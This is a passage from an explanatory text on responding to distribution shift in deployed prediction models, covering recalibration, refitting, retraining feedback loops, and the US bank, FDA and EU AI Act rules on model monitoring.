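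When concept shift leaves the records unchanged, users need outcomes or information from outside the data to notice it. A lender has to wait to see whether borrowers repay, but its staff can find out that a town's main employer is about to close. North Carolina announced the start date of its Medicaid expansion more than two months in advance, so an agency that followed the news would have known that its model would soon be wrong about Carl before any enrolment record showed it.

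## Correcting, restricting or withdrawing a model

A North Carolina agency that knows its coverage model will soon be wrong about Carl has to decide what to do with the model. The table lists the options, starting with those that keep most of the old model.

| Response | What changes | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Which scores lead to action | The new base rate, or a new view of what each error costs |
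| Recalibrate | The probabilities, but not the order of cases | The new base rate, or some recent outcomes |
| Refit | How much each recorded fact counts | Many recent outcomes |
| Redesign | The inputs, the outcome or the type of model | New data, and time to collect them |
| Restrict | Who gets a score | Another way to decide about everyone else |
| Withdraw | Whether anyone gets a score | Another way to decide about everyone |

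Withdrawing a model can be quicker than making a smaller change to it. A hospital can switch off an alert in minutes, while refitting the model behind it may take months. It can therefore make sense to stop using a model first and then work out how to repair it.

### Correcting for a new base rate

If the base rate changes under strict label shift, one multiplication corrects every prediction:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

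In the TableShift insurance task, 22.4% of people without disabilities had public coverage, compared with 63.6% of disabled people. The odds of coverage are therefore 0.289 in the first group and 1.747 in the second, about 6.05 times as high. To adjust a prediction for this difference, multiply its odds by 6.05. A predicted chance of 20% has odds of 0.25, which become 1.51, or a chance of about 60%.

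Instead of correcting the scores, the agency could lower the cutoff for "covered" from 50% to about 14%. This would lead to the same decisions, because an old score of about 14% corresponds to a corrected score of 50%. Correcting the scores is still better for anyone who reads them as probabilities, such as an outreach worker deciding whether a long drive is worthwhile.

A threshold may also need to change when the model is still accurate. If a hospital loses half its nurses, it may have to phone only patients with a risk above 30% instead of 20%, even though no patient's risk has changed.

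The correction assumes that people with coverage have the same mix of recorded facts as people with coverage in the training data, and that the same is true of people without coverage. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives the example of a model from a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis, which may underestimate risk at a hospital where 20% do. If patients with sepsis have the same mix of recorded facts at both hospitals, and so do patients without it, the odds the model predicts should be multiplied by 2.25 at the second hospital. A predicted risk of 20% then becomes 36%.

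The correction fails under more general kinds of concept shift. Suppose 100 disabled people all have an old score of 20%, which the correction raises to 60%. Fifty of them have jobs, and 40% of that group have public coverage. The other 50 are out of work, and 80% of them have public coverage, many through disability benefits. The corrected score is right on average for the 100 people, but it is 20 points too high for those with jobs and 20 points too low for those out of work. An outreach team that contacted everyone with a score below 50% would contact none of them, although 30 of the people with jobs have no public coverage.

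A user who has no recent outcomes can estimate the new base rate from the share of cases the model flags:

new base rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

Dana's lender has a model with a sensitivity of 40% and a false-alarm rate of 7%. If it flags 26.8% of this month's applicants, the estimated base rate is (26.8 − 7)/(40 − 7), or 60%. With 1,000 applicants, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. The estimate relies on the same assumption as the correction. If a recession made borrowers riskier without changing their records, the model would flag the same share of applicants as before, and the formula would give the old base rate even though more borrowers would default.

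### Recalibrating, refitting or redesigning

A user who has some recent outcomes can recalibrate the model by estimating *a* and *b* in the calibration curve, ln(actual odds) = *a* + *b* × ln(predicted odds). The base-rate correction is a special case in which *a* is ln(6.05), about 1.8, and *b* stays at 1. Recalibration keeps cases in the same order if *b* is positive, so it cannot separate the disabled people with jobs from those without.

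Refitting a model estimates a new weight for each recorded fact. For a logistic regression on the 23 facts in Dana's file, that means estimating 24 numbers instead of the one or two needed for recalibration. If the lender has only a few dozen recent defaults, the new weights may reflect chance more than any real change, and the refitted model may be worse than the old one.

Davis and colleagues published a test in 2019 to find the smallest adequate update. It draws repeated random samples of recent cases and applies several updates to each, from no change through recalibration to a full refit. It scores each version on cases left out of the sample and selects the simplest one whose predictions are not significantly worse than the best. Recalibration was not always enough in the group's later study of Veterans Affairs surgical operations. It restored the accuracy of the readmission model but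 not of the models for death and pneumonia, which suggests that those two needed a larger change.

Refitting can't supply information that the table doesn't record, such as the household income on which Medicaid eligibility depends. The agency would have to redesign the model to include income, much as the American Heart Association changed the inputs when it replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT. In the meantime, someone who knows the new Medicaid rules could manually override the model's predictions for low-income childless adults. Such overrides are crude, but unlike a refit, they don't have to wait for the first year's enrolment records.

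### Limiting a model's use

A lender that trained its model only on applicants with credit scores above 63 could keep using it for such applicants and send everyone else to a loan officer. This limits the model to the population the lender tested it on. The lender could later extend the model using the outcomes of loans the officer approves. The restriction mainly disadvantages the excluded applicants, who wait longer for a decision and may already be the people lenders serve worst.

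A hospital that buys a model can restrict it in this way only if it knows who was in the training and test data. In a talk reported in Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026), Marcus Schabacker, head of the health care safety nonprofit ECRI, said suppliers should disclose this information in something like a nutrition label. He also advised buyers to ask who else uses the product and whether those places are similar to their own.

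He also wants hospitals to decide in advance who may intervene. Health Data Management separates this into three decisions: whether to override the system immediately, whether to suspend it across a unit, and whether it is safe to bring back. If nobody is responsible for the third decision, a hospital could restore a model simply because its alerts had been convenient.

Whether to withdraw a model depends on what would replace it. On the TableShift credit task, XGBoost was less accurate for the new applicants than labelling them all positive, so its yes-or-no predictions were of little use there. A readmission model that overestimates everyone's risk may still rank patients better than a nurse can from memory. Without it, a hospital that phones the 50 highest-risk patients each week might choose those patients less well.

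### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

Retraining is the usual answer to drift, but it can make a model worse if the model's predictions have affected the new data. If a nurse calls patients the model rates as high-risk, and the calls keep them out of hospital, a model retrained on the new records may rate them as low-risk, and the calls will stop. A hospital that retrains every year on the latest records alone could end up calling these patients only every other year.

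Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues named this kind of problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the outcomes it is meant to predict. They prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles down if the data respond weakly enough to the model. For example, suppose nurses give more help the higher the score is:

actual risk = 30% − 0.5 × predicted risk

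If the model first predicts a risk of 30%, the observed risk is 15%. Retraining it on each new result brings the observed risk to 22.5%, then 18.75%, and the predictions approach 20%. The model is then well calibrated, because it predicts 20% and 20% of patients return, but it can still be a poor guide to who needs help. A nurse who wants to know a patient's risk without help needs the 30% figure, which no longer appears in the new records.

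In a 2023 simulation using intensive care records from hospitals in New York and Boston, Vaid and colleagues retrained a mortality model after its predictions had led to effective treatment. The retrained model raised more false alarms at the same sensitivity. A mortality model built after a kidney injury model had been in use was also less accurate. The loss of accuracy depends on how well the treatment works and how often staff follow the model, and the researchers had to assume both. They found no updating method that worked in every situation and suggested that hospitals record when staff act on a prediction.

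Lenders have a related problem, because refused applicants leave no repayment records that could correct the model. If the model wrongly rates self-employed applicants as too risky and the lender refuses them all, then after a few years the recent loans used for retraining may include no self-employed borrowers.

One remedy is to accept a few randomly chosen applicants from just beyond the limit. Dana's lender sets its limit at a 20% risk of default, which treats one default as costing as much as four good loans earn. If it lent to 100 applicants with a true risk of 25%, it would expect 75 good loans and 25 defaults, for a net loss equal to the profit on 25 good loans. It would also learn the group's default rate to within about eight percentage points. The lender's loss is small, but the 25 borrowers who default may lose much more, possibly their homes.

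Retraining can also erase patterns a model had learned from rare cases, a problem Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting. An update dominated by recent, typical patients may lower accuracy for an uncommon disease or a small group, even if average accuracy rises. Guan and colleagues suggest mixing old cases into the new training data, limiting how far the model can change, or freezing parts of it. A hospital can also test the new version on uncommon diseases and small groups before replacing the old one.

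There is often time to correct, restrict or withdraw a model. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which the performance of models predicting deaths in hospital declined gradually, but the models could remain effective for more than a year.

### Accurate warnings in Wisconsin schools

Restoring a model's accuracy does little good if nobody acts on its predictions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the Dropout Early Warning System, which Wisconsin's education department ran from 2012 to 2023. The system used more than 40 facts about each pupil in grades 6 to 9 to estimate the risk of dropping out. The department gave schools the scores but no set guidelines on how to act on them, and did not systematically record what the schools did for the pupils.

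In *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (2023), Perdomo, Britton and colleagues studied almost a decade of the system's data. The scores ranked pupils accurately by their risk of dropping out. The system may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but the data were also compatible with no benefit. The researchers also argue that the state could have directed help just as efficiently using only facts about pupils' schools and districts, because dropout was so concentrated in certain places.

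*Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education* (2023) cites experimental evidence that warning systems can reduce chronic absence and course failure. The system tested also guided schools in choosing help for each pupil and following it up, which Wisconsin's did not. This difference fits the idea that the help matters more than the score, though the two studies also measured different outcomes. Recalibrating Wisconsin's scores would probably have changed little. Recording what schools did with the scores would at least have shown whether the help did not work or pupils never got any.

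### US guidance for banks

Regulators constrain some of these choices for lenders and hospitals. In April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines monitoring as evaluating whether a model still performs as expected given possible changes in a bank's products, clients, data or markets. If the model doesn't, the bank may need to adjust it, redevelop it or add an overlay, which is a manual change to its output like the one suggested above for Carl. The regulators also recommend further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use.

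These recommendations are well suited to distribution shift, but they leave almost every detail to the bank. They set no limit on how inaccurate a model may become and no schedule for checking it, whereas the 2011 guidance called for a review at least once a year. They also do not specifically address the missing outcomes of refused applicants.

The guidance is not enforceable either. Regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative AI but covers other AI models, presumably including a tabular foundation model used only to estimate the risk of default. It does not apply to lenders that are not banks.

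At the same time, one of the three regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) refers to an earlier clarification that small community banks do not have to validate their models every year. The regulators announced they would ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

One argument for not requiring small banks to validate their models every year is that they make too few loans to detect a loss of accuracy reliably. Suppose a bank makes 200 loans a year and its model predicts that 5% will default. If the true rate has risen to 7.5%, the bank can expect 15 defaults instead of 10, but a standard test on one year's loans would miss the change more often than not. An annual validation could therefore be expensive and reveal little. But the bank probably buys its model from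 a company with many customers, whose combined loans include enough defaults to detect the problem. The Federal Reserve expects banks to check that the models they buy remain accurate, but acknowledges that suppliers may not share their code, data or methods.

### US rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some prediction models as medical devices. A company that retrains one may need the agency's permission again, which gives it a reason not to update an ageing model. To reduce this problem, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024; current version August 2025) lets a company submit its planned updates along with the original product. The plan describes the changes, explains how the company will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the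 company can make those updates without a new submission.

A company could use such a plan to recalibrate a sepsis model for each new hospital. But a plan can include only changes that somebody foresaw. It is also optional, so it permits updates without requiring anyone to notice when the model needs one.

The FDA is still working out how to monitor models in use. In its *Request For Public Comment* (2025), the agency acknowledged that the usual tests on stored data are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions change. It asked hospitals and companies what triggers a closer check and how they respond when performance declines, but proposed no rules. Its guidance on managing AI devices throughout their use has been in draft since January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finishing it is among the agency's top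 priorities for the 12 months from October 2026.

On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026) announced an FDA contract to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. Schabacker had said in November that ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to do this, but he gave no timetable. Health Data Management also reports that ECRI has extended its existing network for reporting device problems to cover AI. A reporting network can pick up a dramatic failure, but nurses are less likely to report that predicted risks have gradually become a few points too high.

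Ray's readmission score may fall outside these rules if the hospital built it for its own use. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. He opposes both regulating them like commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Treating every local recalibration as a new product could discourage hospitals from fixing their models, but without outside checks a hospital may miss the same errors for years.

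The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a badly judged regulatory framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. These comments concern generative AI, whose risks are broader and harder to test. The objection has less force for a readmission score, which is easier to monitor because it is a single probability that a hospital can compare with patients' outcomes.

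### Duties under the EU AI Act

Unlike the US guidance for banks, the European Union's AI Act imposes legally binding duties. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) list evaluating people's creditworthiness and their eligibility for essential public benefits among the uses the Act treats as high-risk. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Essential Services*, systems that help decide whether to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits can greatly affect people's livelihoods. An outreach tool that only suggests whom to contact may not count as high-risk on this ground, because it does not decide eligibility.

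*Targeted stakeholder consultation on classification of AI systems as high risk*, by the banking trade body AFME, lists the EU AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, including good data governance, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The provider, usually the organisation that developed the system, must also assess whether it complies before putting it on the market. Several of the Act's rules are directly relevant when populations or conditions change. Training data must take account of the place and setting in which the system will be used. Systems that keep learning must be designed to limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. An organisation that has reason to think a system it uses endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and inform the provider.

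*Article 72*, as published by the AI Act Service Desk, also requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. Banks and other financial firms can build this into the monitoring they already do under financial law. The Act sets no limit on how much accuracy a system may lose, and does not specify what a lender should do while it waits two years for outcomes. The European Commission must publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

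None of these duties yet applies to credit scoring or public benefits. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for these uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* and National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The monitoring duty is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems are also postponed. In practice, it should therefore not affect these uses before December 2027.

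The cost of complying was one reason for the delay. Lawmakers acknowledge in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that late technical standards made the burden on companies heavier than expected. Even after the delay, a lender that waits for the Commission's template will have only three months to adapt its monitoring before the duties begin.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market. Under the Act, these systems remain exempt only until their design changes significantly, though those that public authorities use must eventually comply anyway. A private lender could therefore have a legal reason to delay redesigning an old credit model, even after finding that it no longer works well.
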